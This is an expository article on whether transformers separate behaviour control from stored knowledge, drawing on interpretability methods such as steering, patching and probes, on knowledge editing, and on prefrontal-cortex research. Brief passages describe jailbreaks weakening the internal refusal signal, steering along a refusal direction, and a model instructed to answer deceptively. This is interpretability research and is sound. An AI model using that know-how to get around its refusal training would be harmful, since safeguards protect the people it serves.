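# Separating behavior control from stored knowledge in transformers

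## How a transformer computes, and how researchers test its parts

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training sets its billions of numerical weights, but nobody specifies what each weight should do, so only experiments can establish what each part of a trained model does. The field that runs these experiments is called mechanistic interpretability. One of its open questions is whether the parts that select a behavior are distinct from the parts that store knowledge, and whether anyone can change a model's behavior without disturbing its stored knowledge.

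A chat model trained to decline dangerous requests will usually refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but it may answer if the request is placed inside a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around that training. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that under some jailbreaks, the model's internal state still marked the request as harmful, while the internal signal for declining had weakened. When Zhao and colleagues artificially added the signal for declining, a model refused to explain how to make a cake, but still answered "No" when asked whether the cake request could cause harm. That answer is weak evidence on its own, because "No" is also a word of refusal. The stronger evidence is that adding the signal for harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", which adding the signal for declining generally failed to do. Recognizing danger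 therefore doesn't by itself determine how a model responds, and finding out what does requires some knowledge of how a transformer works.

### One token's route through the model

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses an invented miniature circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Real circuits are messier, but this one has every part relevant here.

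The model first converts the token "Peace" into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer then reads from the stream, meaning that it multiplies the vector by learned matrices, and adds its result back. A layer has two blocks, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which act in turn:

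h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Many attention heads work in parallel, and they are the only components that move information between positions. In the miniature circuit, a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" into the stream at "Peace". A neuron in the next layer's MLP responds to the combination of the two words and adds a vector that favors "Prize". After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score per possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

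An MLP transforms each position separately, using the formula W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ compares the stream vector h with many learned patterns, the nonlinear function σ determines how strongly each pattern responds, and W₂ adds a vector for each response. This resembles a lookup table. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes MLPs as often retrieving facts and attention as mainly routing information.

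The arrangement is tractable because, ignoring some rescaling between blocks, the final stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of every head and MLP.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that each head does two mathematically separate jobs. The QK ("query" and "key") circuit scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, and softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The OV ("output" and "value") circuit determines what the head writes when it reads a position.

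Suppose a head at "Peace" can read from two positions, "Nobel" and "Peace" itself, and that the stream has only two coordinates. The QK circuit gives "Nobel" a score of 2 and "Peace" a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 and 0.12. The OV circuit converts the content at "Nobel" into (3, 0) and the content at "Peace" into (0, 1). The head then writes the weighted sum, 0.88 × (3, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 1), or about (2.64, 0.12). The table shows the effect of changing one circuit while keeping the other fixed.

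| Case | Weight on "Nobel" | Weight on "Peace" | Head writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | 0.88 | 0.12 | (2.64, 0.12) |
| QK changed: the two scores trade places | 0.12 | 0.88 | (0.36, 0.88) |
| OV changed: "Nobel" now yields (−3, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | (−2.64, 0.12) |

Changing the QK circuit changes how much the head reads from each position, but not what each position would contribute if the head read it. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they imagine running the model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights frozen. If the model has no MLPs, the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

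The split produces characteristic mistakes. In a one-layer model, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because no single head can represent the three-way relation among the words. The separation is less clean in deeper models. Both circuits read from the same residual stream, so an earlier head's output can change where a later head reads, what it passes on, or both.

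### Directions and steering

A model's activations are the vectors it computes during a run. Much research on them concerns directions, which are lines in activation space along which some property of the input or output varies. If v is a vector of length one along such a line, the dot product v·h measures how far an activation h lies along it. Researchers study directions because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role. If the stream is rotated together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model behaves exactly as before. Many properties seem to vary along straight lines, but Barez and colleagues also list representations that are curved or spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat linearity as a useful approximation.

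The simplest way to find a direction is difference-in-means. Collect activations at the same layer and token position for two sets of inputs, A and B, and subtract the averages:

v = mean of h over A − mean of h over B

If a model's activations average (4, 1) on requests it declines and (1, 1) on requests it answers, the difference is (3, 0). Researchers call this difference the refusal direction. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the declined requests are also longer, the vector also reflects length, so the method depends on well-matched inputs.

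A direction can also serve as a tool. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, write the steering rule as

h ← h + αs

where s is the steering vector and α the strength. With s = (3, 0) and α = 1, an activation at (1, 1) moves to (4, 1), the average for declined requests. A negative α pushes the other way. The weights of the model stay the same throughout, and the effect ends when the additions stop. In one example from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), adding the refusal direction made a model decline a harmless question about the health benefits of yoga.

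### Tests that trace or change the computation

Direct attribution relies on the stream being a sum. If the final rescaling is held fixed, the logits are also a sum, so researchers can project a single head's output onto the direction that separates "Prize" from a rival word and measure how far that head moved the model toward "Prize". This takes little compute and covers every component, but it counts only what a component sends straight to the output. In the Nobel circuit, it would attribute the effect to the neuron and almost none of it to the head, although the neuron depends on the head. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) reports an example of this limitation in a real model, Qwen3-8B. A head that other tests picked out as a likely trigger for refusal ranked only 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct attribution.

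Ablation removes something and measures the damage. Researchers overwrite a component's activation with zeros or, a little more defensibly, with its average over many inputs. They can also ablate a single direction v by subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

h ← h − (v·h / ‖v‖²) v

A drop in performance after ablation shows that the model depended on the component, but not what the component did. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations represent the landmark, but also that the sentence is in English and that it states a location. Ablation may damage any of these. A small drop doesn't prove that the component was unimportant, because some models contain backup heads that take over when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect.

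Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run instead of deleting it. For example, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one activation with the saved one, and measure how far the output shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris". The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Changing the landmark traces how the model recalls a fact. If the prompts instead differ in whether they say "in the city of" or "in the country of", the experiment traces how the model determines *which* fact about the Colosseum to recall, which is much closer to the question of control.

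Researchers use patching to test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behavior. To test necessity, they put an activation from a corrupted run (one whose prompt lacks the relevant feature) into a clean run and see whether the behavior breaks. To test sufficiency, they put a clean activation into a corrupted run and see whether the behavior returns. In the Nobel circuit, the necessity test identifies the head, the neuron and both word vectors, but the sufficiency test on single components identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output alone does not bring the behavior back, because the neuron also needs to receive "Peace".

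The circuit is in effect an AND gate, and necessity tests suit AND gates. In an OR gate, either of two components is enough, so breaking one changes nothing and a sufficiency test works better. An experimenter who runs only one kind of test can therefore miss half of a mechanism. A refinement called path patching limits the change to a single connection, and can distinguish a component that passes a signal on from one that only boosts a signal already on its way to the output.

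Even a careful patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment, and it also depends on the measurement. Researchers often track the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. A patch that only damages the model can raise this number, because the model strongly favors the wrong answer at the start of a corrupted run. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behavior.

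Researchers can use steering to test whether pushing activations along a direction produces the predicted behavior. If it does so consistently, the direction has causal influence, but the model may not normally use it to produce that behavior. The added vector can affect several properties at once or produce the same behavior through an unintended path, and Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found on one task may fail on another. Success also doesn't show that the direction is the model's only representation of the property.

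### Why readable information may be idle

A probe is a simple classifier, usually of the form w·h + b, that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations without changing anything inside the model. High accuracy shows at most that the property is decodable, and it doesn't always show that. Frank found that probes for political content could reach 100% accuracy, but so could probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. The two differed only when tested on a political topic left out of training, where the real probes kept 91 to 100% accuracy and the shuffled-label probes fell to chance.

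Even if the probe passes that test, the property may play no part in the model's behavior, because an activation can contain information that no later component uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from a vision transformer that counts objects. In the final layers, a probe can read the count from positions all over the image, but by then attention appears to have stopped carrying the count to the summary position that the answer depends on.

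*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a companion study to Frank's, reports that probes detect political content in the language model Yi-1.5-9B with high accuracy, yet the model refused none of the political prompts in English and only 6.2% in Chinese. This rules out a fixed link from detection to refusal, though the information could still affect the answers in other ways.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three levels of evidence that a network "represents" something. Weak decodability means that a probe works on new examples similar to those it was trained on. Strong decodability means that the same probe also works, without retraining, on deliberately altered inputs. Steerability means that editing the signal changes what the model does.

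The most direct measurement of the gap relies on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many features respond to one recognizable concept.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used such features to analyze a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating 16 features that ranked high in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for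 random features.

So the probe-only features had a weak effect. Part of the gap also came from how the researchers had ranked them. When they ranked the features by activity as well as alignment with the probe, the flip rate rose to 17.6%. Across 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. These features therefore pushed the model toward saying "True" whatever the facts were, and ablating them did not make it honest.

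## Control signals in theories of the human brain

The features that Tiwari and colleagues ablated in Gemma had pushed it toward one particular answer, "True". Research on cognitive control, the ability to act on a goal when habit or distraction favors something else, instead studies a push toward one route of processing over another. The information travelling along that route then determines the answer. *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (Miller and Cohen, 2001) gives the best-known account of how the brain might produce such a push, called guided activation theory.

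### Guided activation theory

The theory builds on biased competition, a model of visual attention that Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed in 1995. In their model, neurons that respond to different parts of a scene inhibit one another. When someone looks for a red object, a signal from elsewhere in the brain further excites the neurons that respond to red, which then suppress the competing neurons. Miller and Cohen extended this idea to memory retrieval, emotional evaluation and the choice of movements. They placed the source of the signals in the prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain. Neurons there keep firing in patterns that represent the current goal and the means of reaching it, and this sustained activity supports the pathways required for the task.

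"An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function" gives the example of a pedestrian at a street corner. In most of the world, pedestrians should look left first, and the habit is strong. In England, they should look right first. Reminders of being in England activate a prefrontal pattern that supports the weaker pathway for looking right. If that pattern fades, the pedestrian looks left again. With enough practice, the weaker pathway becomes strong enough to work without this support.

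Miller and Cohen call the role of the prefrontal cortex "modulatory rather than transmissive" and compare it to a switch operator on a railroad. The trains carry information from stimuli to responses. The operator sets the tracks but isn't part of the route, and isn't needed where trains have no risk of colliding. The effects of frontal damage fit this account. In a card-sorting test whose rule changes without warning, patients learn the first rule without much trouble but fail to adapt when it changes. One patient making coffee could still perform each action but did them in the wrong order, stirring the coffee before adding the cream.

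This theory needs no separate command for inhibition. Supporting one pathway is enough, because competing representations suppress each other locally. Asp, Manzel and colleagues (2013) argue in *Benefit of the doubt* that the prefrontal cortex does the opposite, selecting only by marking wrong or irrelevant representations as false. They point to patients with damage to its lower middle part, who believed misleading magazine advertisements more than other patients and healthy people did, even when the advertisement carried a disclaimer. But the first theory could also explain this result. If the disclaimer is the weaker of two competing influences on belief, losing positive support for it would make patients credulous too.

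### A worked model of the Stroop task

In the Stroop task, people see color words printed in colored ink and either read the word or name the ink color. People take roughly 100 milliseconds longer to say "red" when they see the word GREEN in red ink than when they see a row of red Xs. The ink color has almost no effect on reading. This difference can't arise only because reading is faster and produces a response first, since showing the color as much as 400 milliseconds before the word still doesn't disrupt reading.

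In *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) explained the Stroop effect by the difference in strength between two pathways in a small neural network. They trained the network on words about ten times as often as on colors, and the word pathway became stronger.

The version below is an illustration with round numbers. Each pathway has one hidden unit for red and one for green, and each unit applies the logistic function to its input minus 4:

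activity = 1 / (1 + e^−(input − 4))

The ink color sends an input of 2 to the matching color unit, and the printed word sends 3 to the matching word unit because reading is better practiced. Each response adds the activity of its color unit and word unit. A control input, when present, sends 4 to both color units.

| Case | Color unit, red | Color unit, green | Word unit, red | Word unit, green | Total for "red" | Total for "green" |
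|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN in red ink, no control | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| GREEN in red ink, control to color | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| No stimulus, control to color | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Without control, the word produces more activation than the ink (0.27 versus 0.12), and the model reads "green". With control, the ink produces more activation than the word (0.88 versus 0.27), and the model names the ink color. The control input does not itself supply an answer. In the last row, where there is no stimulus, both color units are at 0.50 and the model names no color. In the published model, too, each control unit connects equally to every hidden unit in its pathway, so Cohen and colleagues call its effect "strictly modulatory".

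The curved shape of the logistic function makes this possible. Red ink raises its unit from 0.02 to 0.12 without control, a gain of 0.10, and from 0.50 to 0.88 with control, a gain of 0.38. If the units were linear, control would raise the red and green units by the same amount, and the ink would have the same effect as before. Steering a transformer also adds a constant vector, so it too can change the model's sensitivity to its input only if some later step is nonlinear.

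The word still interferes with color naming. When the ink is red and there is no word, "red" leads by 0.38. Adding the word GREEN cuts the lead to 0.13, and in the published model a smaller lead means a longer wait before a response reaches its threshold. If the control input goes to the word pathway instead, conflicting ink reduces the correct response's lead by only 0.10, compared with 0.25 for a conflicting word in color naming.

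The trained network behaves much like the illustration. Its hidden units have a resting bias of about −4, and its input weights are 2.63 for words and 2.20 for colors. Without support from the control units, a word drives its hidden unit to an activation of 0.20 and a color to 0.14. The network also reproduces the finding that a conflicting word slows people more than a matching word speeds them up. It matches people less well on two tasks of similar strength, which disrupt each other much more in people than in the model.

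An experiment by Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar shows that strength is relative. They taught people to call arbitrary shapes by color names. Early in training, the shapes' actual colors disrupted shape naming. After 20 days, the shapes disrupted color naming instead. Color naming looked automatic when its competitor was weak, but seemed to need control once the competitor became strong.

The model's control units have the same kind of connections as the rest of the network, which matters for anyone who hopes to find control machinery in a trained network. Cohen and colleagues also note that a module could modulate one pathway while carrying information in another, so control in this model is a role that a component plays in a particular computation.

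The other is that a bias can act on responses as well as on pathways. Dunbar had people name pictures of five animals, each with a word printed over it. Naming took 657 milliseconds without a conflicting word, 748 with the name of an animal outside the set, and 781 with the name of another animal in the set. The model came within a few milliseconds of each figure once the researchers gave a slight negative bias to the responses outside the set. This bias already contains some information about the answer, since it favors five animals over the others. A bias toward a single response would specify the answer. Whether a signal counts as control therefore depends partly on how finely it distinguishes between responses.

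### What the prefrontal cortex stores

In Miller and Cohen's guided activation theory, the prefrontal cortex holds information, although the pathway from input to output does not run through it. Their minimal requirements for a control system include holding representations that can select the right pathways, keeping them active despite distraction, and replacing them when the goal changes. The system must also exchange signals with a wide range of brain regions and learn new goals and rules. In the pedestrian example, the prefrontal pattern even includes information about which way to look. Some summaries therefore oversimplify the theory when they say that the back of the brain holds knowledge and the front only switches between pieces of it.

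Recordings from monkeys support the claim that the prefrontal cortex represents rules. In one experiment, monkeys learned to look left or right after seeing a particular object. The most common type of neuron in the lateral prefrontal cortex, 44% of the total, responded to a specific pairing of object and direction. Relatively few responded to the object or the direction alone. In another experiment, monkeys alternated between three rules that used the same cues and responses, and the activity of more than half the neurons depended on the rule.

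There is also causal evidence that the prefrontal cortex influences other regions. When researchers deactivated its lateral part, neurons in visual areas responded less to a cue that mattered for the task.

A study of visual memory, which Miller and Cohen cite in support of the theory, fits the railroad analogy less well. Tomita and colleagues (1999) trained monkeys to recall one object on seeing another. They cut the fibers that connect the visual memory areas of the two hemispheres, so that a cue shown on one side could not reach the opposite area directly. Neurons in that area still reflected the recalled object, though with a delay. The activity disappeared only when the researchers also cut the connection between the two prefrontal cortices. The memory may well have been stored in the visual area, but the signal from the prefrontal cortex had to be specific enough to pick out one object.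 Miller and Cohen's framework treats this signal as a retrieval cue, which is a form of bias, but it is much more specific than the uniform input in the Stroop model.

In *Human prefrontal cortex*, Wood and Grafman (2003) distinguish theories in which the prefrontal cortex processes information stored elsewhere from theories that specify what it stores itself. They argue that the second approach fits the evidence better and yields more testable hypotheses. On Jordan Grafman's account, the prefrontal cortex stores "structured event complexes", meaning knowledge of how events typically unfold, such as the steps of a restaurant meal. In *Category-Specific Representations of Social and Nonsocial Knowledge in the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Wood, Romero and colleagues tested this idea by scanning people while they sorted words and phrases into social and nonsocial activities, and comparing this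 with sorting the same kind of material by font. *Contextual Modulation of Semantic Coherence in vmPFC Patients' Mental Constructions* (2026) cites findings from lesion studies that prefrontal damage makes it harder to put the events of a familiar script in order and to tell where the script ends.

None of this rules out a control function. Sorting phrases by meaning takes selection as well as knowledge, and putting the steps of a script in the wrong order resembles the coffee-making errors that Miller and Cohen attribute to lost coordination. Both sides also place learned information in the prefrontal cortex, which narrows their disagreement to whether that information includes knowledge of events as well as goals and rules.

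### How goals enter and leave working memory

If the prefrontal cortex is the switch operator, something has to determine which switches it sets. In the Stroop model, the researchers turned on the control units themselves and explicitly left aside how people interpret instructions or decide where to direct attention. If a second controller in the brain directed the first, it would need a third to direct it, and so on without end. Psychologists call this the problem of the homunculus, the little person in the head. Miller and Cohen say a theory of control must work without a homunculus.

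Miller and Cohen's proposed solution is learning through dopamine. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in bursts when a reward, or a sign of a coming reward, arrives unexpectedly. A burst might briefly open the prefrontal cortex to new input, so a new goal can replace the old one, and at the same time strengthen the connections active at that moment. If a burst lets in a goal that leads to success, the same situation becomes more likely to trigger the same update in future. Over many repetitions, the system could learn without an instructor when to change its goals. Miller and Cohen left open whether this could support nested goals, as when a chess player drops a planned move but keeps the strategy.

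In later models, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, do much of this work. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* (2025) describes these models as having a gate between working memory and both perception and long-term memory. The gate opens to let new information update the contents of working memory and closes to protect them from interference. In the most influential version, several parallel loops connect the prefrontal cortex with the basal ganglia, which could in principle allow one item to change while others stay the same. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly discuss these models in *Towards an executive without a homunculus* (2007).

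A gate of this kind determines when a goal enters working memory, whereas bias is the effect the goal has on other brain regions while it is held there. The two could fail separately. A patient might hold on to an outdated rule because gating failed, or hold the right rule but not act on it because bias failed.

Brain imaging gives some support to both maintenance and updating. Reynolds, O'Reilly and colleagues (2012), in *The Function and Organization of Lateral Prefrontal Cortex*, asked people to respond to letters whose meaning depended on earlier cues. Regions across the lateral prefrontal cortex showed brief activity when the relevant cue changed from trial to trial, and sustained activity when one cue governed a whole block of trials. People also took slightly longer to respond to the cues when they brought new information on every trial (1,043 milliseconds, compared with 1,006).

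In a Stroop study that Miller and Cohen describe, an instruction to name the ink color produced more prefrontal activity than an instruction to read the word. The difference appeared during a delay of several seconds before any word was shown. This looks like the last row of the table above, where a pathway is ready but has no input. The anterior cingulate cortex became active later, more strongly when word and ink conflicted. Miller and Cohen suggest that it detects conflict and signals a need for more control, but they caution that the causal link needs further study.

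### Selection without blocking irrelevant input

The Stroop model weakens irrelevant information before it reaches the response. Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues (2013) suggested another possibility. *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* describes how they trained monkeys to watch moving colored dots and report either the main color or the main direction of motion, depending on context. They also trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, on the same task. Irrelevant evidence still reached the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, and the network showed how recurrent dynamics could accumulate the relevant evidence and let the irrelevant evidence die away.

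The effect of evidence on the decision is the dot product s·i, where i is the input vector the evidence produces and s is the direction along which the circuit accumulates evidence. Suppose color evidence always produces the input (2, 0). When color matters, s is (1, 0) and the effect is 2. When motion matters, s is (0, 1) and the effect is 0. The input is the same in both contexts, so a probe could read the color evidence equally well in both, even though it affects the decision only when color matters.

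A brain could also change the input itself. The difference between contexts 1 and 2 splits exactly into two parts:

s₁·i₁ − s₂·i₂ = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

Here Δ marks the difference between the contexts and a bar marks their average. The Δi term is the contribution of changed input, and the Δs term is the contribution of changed dynamics. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* uses the Δi term to caution that even a large change in sensory input has no effect on the choice unless it aligns with s̄. Evidence that context alters sensory responses is therefore not enough to show that the alteration selects the behavior.

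Researchers still disagree about how much irrelevant evidence the brain blocks before it reaches the regions that make the decision. The data in *Individual variability* contradict early gating, in which none of this evidence reaches those regions, but do not rule out subtler changes in the input. The paper lists several studies on each side. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (2023) provides evidence for early gating. It reports that the medial prefrontal cortex encoded the relevant stimulus but not the irrelevant one, and that a gating mechanism seemed to operate in the auditory cortex.

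Irrelevant evidence reaching the prefrontal cortex is not in itself a problem for guided activation theory, since the word GREEN also gets through in the Stroop model. Where the evidence accumulates is a harder question for the theory. If the prefrontal cortex both receives the color of the dots and turns it into a choice, then the pathway does run through it in this task.

### Neurons that mix rules with content

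A related difficulty is that the same prefrontal neurons often carry both the rule and the stimulus. For example, a neuron might respond to red only while the color rule applies. Neuroscientists call this nonlinear mixed selectivity, and Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that it is important for complex tasks.

Suppose, for example, that one neuron is active (1) under the color rule and silent (0) under the motion rule, and another is active for stimulus A and silent for stimulus B. The four combinations of rule and stimulus then lie at the corners of a square: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose also that the correct response is "left" for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and "right" for the other two. No straight line separates the "left" corners from the "right" ones, so a downstream neuron cannot produce the response by thresholding a weighted sum of the two activities. Adding a third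 neuron that fires only for the combination (1, 1) makes this possible. If x, y and z are the activities of the three neurons, the sum x + y − 2z equals 1 for both "left" cases and 0 for both "right" cases.

The third neuron gives the population's activity an extra dimension. As *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains, the number of distinctions that a simple readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the third neuron also makes control harder to isolate, because removing it would damage the representation of both the rule and the stimulus.

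It is less certain how common such neurons are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (2022) found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas, although more in the prefrontal one. The mixture also does not seem purely random. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) found that models with fixed random connections only partly explained the responses of monkeys' neurons.

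Neurons that each respond to both control and content can still form a population in which the two are separable. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025) points out that mixed selectivity can let a population encode several variables with little interference when other regions read out just one. Separability then depends on the geometry of the activity, specifically which directions carry which variable and whether a direction keeps its meaning when the content changes.

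*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) found a clear example of a content-independent code in the prefrontal cortex of primates that judged whether two numbers were the same or different. Neural activity represented the numbers precisely, along with details such as their order. It represented the decision in a separate low-dimensional subspace that did not depend on which numbers were involved, and the readout generalized to new pairs. However, a same-or-different decision is an answer, so the finding does not show that the code controls anything.

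In *The Dimensionality of Neural Coding for Cognitive Control Is Gradually Transformed*, Chiou, Duncan and Jefferies (2025) studied control more directly by varying the difficulty of five tasks during brain imaging and examining which conditions produced similar activity. Toward the upper rear of the lateral prefrontal cortex, activity had few dimensions, tracked difficulty and generalized across tasks. Toward the lower front, it had more dimensions and reflected the structure of particular tasks. The region in between was tuned to individual task sets. The coding therefore changed gradually from general to task-specific.

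Researchers still disagree about how the lateral prefrontal cortex is organized. Badre (2024), in *What Is the Nature of the Hierarchical Organization of Lateral Prefrontal Cortex?*, calls its top-down influence on the rest of the brain "mostly uncontroversial", but some theorists deny that the parts involved in control have any systematic organization. Against them, Badre cites an analysis of 14,371 imaging studies. Position from back to front within the region accounted for around 40% of the variation in what other brain regions were active at the same time.

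### Patients who lose knowledge and patients who lose control of it

Some of the most direct evidence that the brain separates control from content comes from people with brain damage. Matthew Lambon Ralph, Elizabeth Jefferies and colleagues developed a theory called controlled semantic cognition. It holds that knowledge of what things are and what words mean depends on the anterior temporal lobes, toward the front of each side of the brain, and that a different network, which includes parts of the prefrontal cortex, selects the knowledge that suits the task.

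In 2006, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph compared two groups of patients who failed the same range of tests of meaning. One group had semantic dementia, in which the anterior temporal lobes waste away. The other had aphasia, a language disorder, after strokes that damaged the left prefrontal cortex or the region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

Patients with semantic dementia tended to fail on the same items across tests and did worse on less familiar things, as one would expect if their knowledge had decayed. The stroke patients were less consistent between tests that required different kinds of selection, and familiarity made little difference. They also made errors that revealed knowledge of the object, such as saying "nuts" for a picture of a squirrel. Hearing the first sound of the right word often helped them name a picture, but did little for the patients with semantic dementia.

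A hint of a single sound doesn't teach anyone what a squirrel is. If it restores the name, the knowledge must have survived, and the hint has supplied some of the bias that the damaged brain could not. The comparison between the two groups approaches a double dissociation, in which each kind of damage impairs one function and spares the other. It falls short because both groups scored badly on the same tests and differed only in the pattern of their errors. Strokes also damage large areas. Damage outside the prefrontal cortex produced similar problems, which suggests that control depends on a distributed network.

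Frontotemporal dementia often disrupts social behavior, which also raises the question of whether patients have lost stored knowledge or control over its use. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* compares a social version of controlled semantic cognition with Grafman's theory of event complexes. Both place general knowledge of social concepts in the anterior temporal lobes. They disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex regulates the use of that knowledge, as controlled semantic cognition holds, or stores sequences of social events, as Grafman's theory holds. Hints could help to decide between them. If a patient can reconstruct a social routine after a prompt that reveals none of the missing steps, the routine is still stored somewhere and the patient has lost control over its retrieval.

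## Content stores, and what separating control from them would mean

A hint can show that a patient's knowledge survived brain damage, but not where the brain stores it. In a transformer, researchers can search for stored knowledge directly, and much of that search has focused on the MLPs.

### MLPs as memories

Without its bias terms, the MLP formula is a sum over neurons:

MLP(h) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ·h) vᵢ

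In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed reading each MLP neuron as a key paired with a value. Neuron i's key kᵢ is a row of W₁, the pattern the neuron responds to, and its value vᵢ is a column of W₂, the vector it adds to the residual stream. In the model they examined, keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface patterns, such as phrases with the same last word, while keys in the upper layers responded more to topics. On this reading, an MLP is a content store, meaning weights or activations from which a model retrieves specific information such as a fact.

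An MLP works much like a key-value memory, but not exactly. A sparse key-value memory scores every key against a query, keeps the few best matches, converts their scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of their values (Zhao and Jones, 2026, *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*). An MLP applies σ to each neuron separately, so any number of entries can respond at once. A fact may therefore come from many entries that each contribute a little.

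In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find individual facts and rewrite them. They added noise to the token vectors of a subject's name, such as the name of a landmark, and used activation patching to find what brought the right answer back. MLPs in the middle layers had a large effect at the last token of the name. The researchers then edited the second matrix of one such MLP. Let a be the list of neuron activations that the name produces, and v* the output that would lead the model to the new answer. A simplified version of their update is

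W₂ ← W₂ + (v* − W₂a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

After the update, W₂a equals v*, so the name now retrieves the new answer. The output for any other name, with activations a′, changes by the same correction multiplied by (a·a′)/‖a‖². If that ratio is 0.5, the other name gets half of the correction. The published method uses statistics about typical activations to limit this effect, but *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which edits conflicted with the model's other knowledge, distorted it, or failed to hold across contexts.

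Successful edits seemed to confirm that the search had found where the model stored the fact. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this inference in 2023 and found almost no relation between how strongly the search pointed to a layer and how well an edit in that layer worked. One explanation is that an edit can leave the original record unchanged and still succeed, by writing a new answer elsewhere on the route to the output that is strong enough to override the old one. Meng's update would then work much like a steering vector triggered by a particular name, and its success would be little evidence of where the original fact was stored.

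### Sorting weights by how many inputs use them

More recently, researchers have looked for whole classes of stored material instead of single facts. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) examines the curvature of the loss, where the loss is the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Curvature along a direction in the weights indicates how sharply the error rises when the weights move that way. It is high for a single passage that a model has memorized word for word, because a small change to the relevant weights stops the model from reciting the passage correctly.

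A direction with high curvature on one passage can have low curvature when averaged over many. Suppose that 1,000 passages each depend on a different direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others. Each direction then has an average curvature of only 0.1. A direction that every passage depends on, with a curvature of 5 each time, has an average of 5. Low average curvature is therefore a sign of weights that are used for only a few inputs.

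To estimate the average, Merullo and colleagues recorded the activations entering each MLP matrix W and the gradients at its output, which indicate how the loss would respond if that output changed. They found the main directions rⱼ of the activations and uᵢ of the gradients, together with the strength of each, μⱼ and λᵢ. Any weight matrix splits exactly into such pairs:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢrⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWrⱼ

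The estimated curvature of a pair is λᵢμⱼ. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, the researchers kept the highest-curvature pairs that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. The table gives the share of the original score that the edited model kept.

| Ability | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
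| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

One of the question-answering tests with a supplied text uses questions from TriviaQA, a trivia test that models usually answer from memory. A general failure to understand questions would therefore have hurt accuracy both with and without the text. The edit generally did more damage to facts whose two halves appear together less often in text. Accuracy on who runs which company fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on a country's largest city barely changed.

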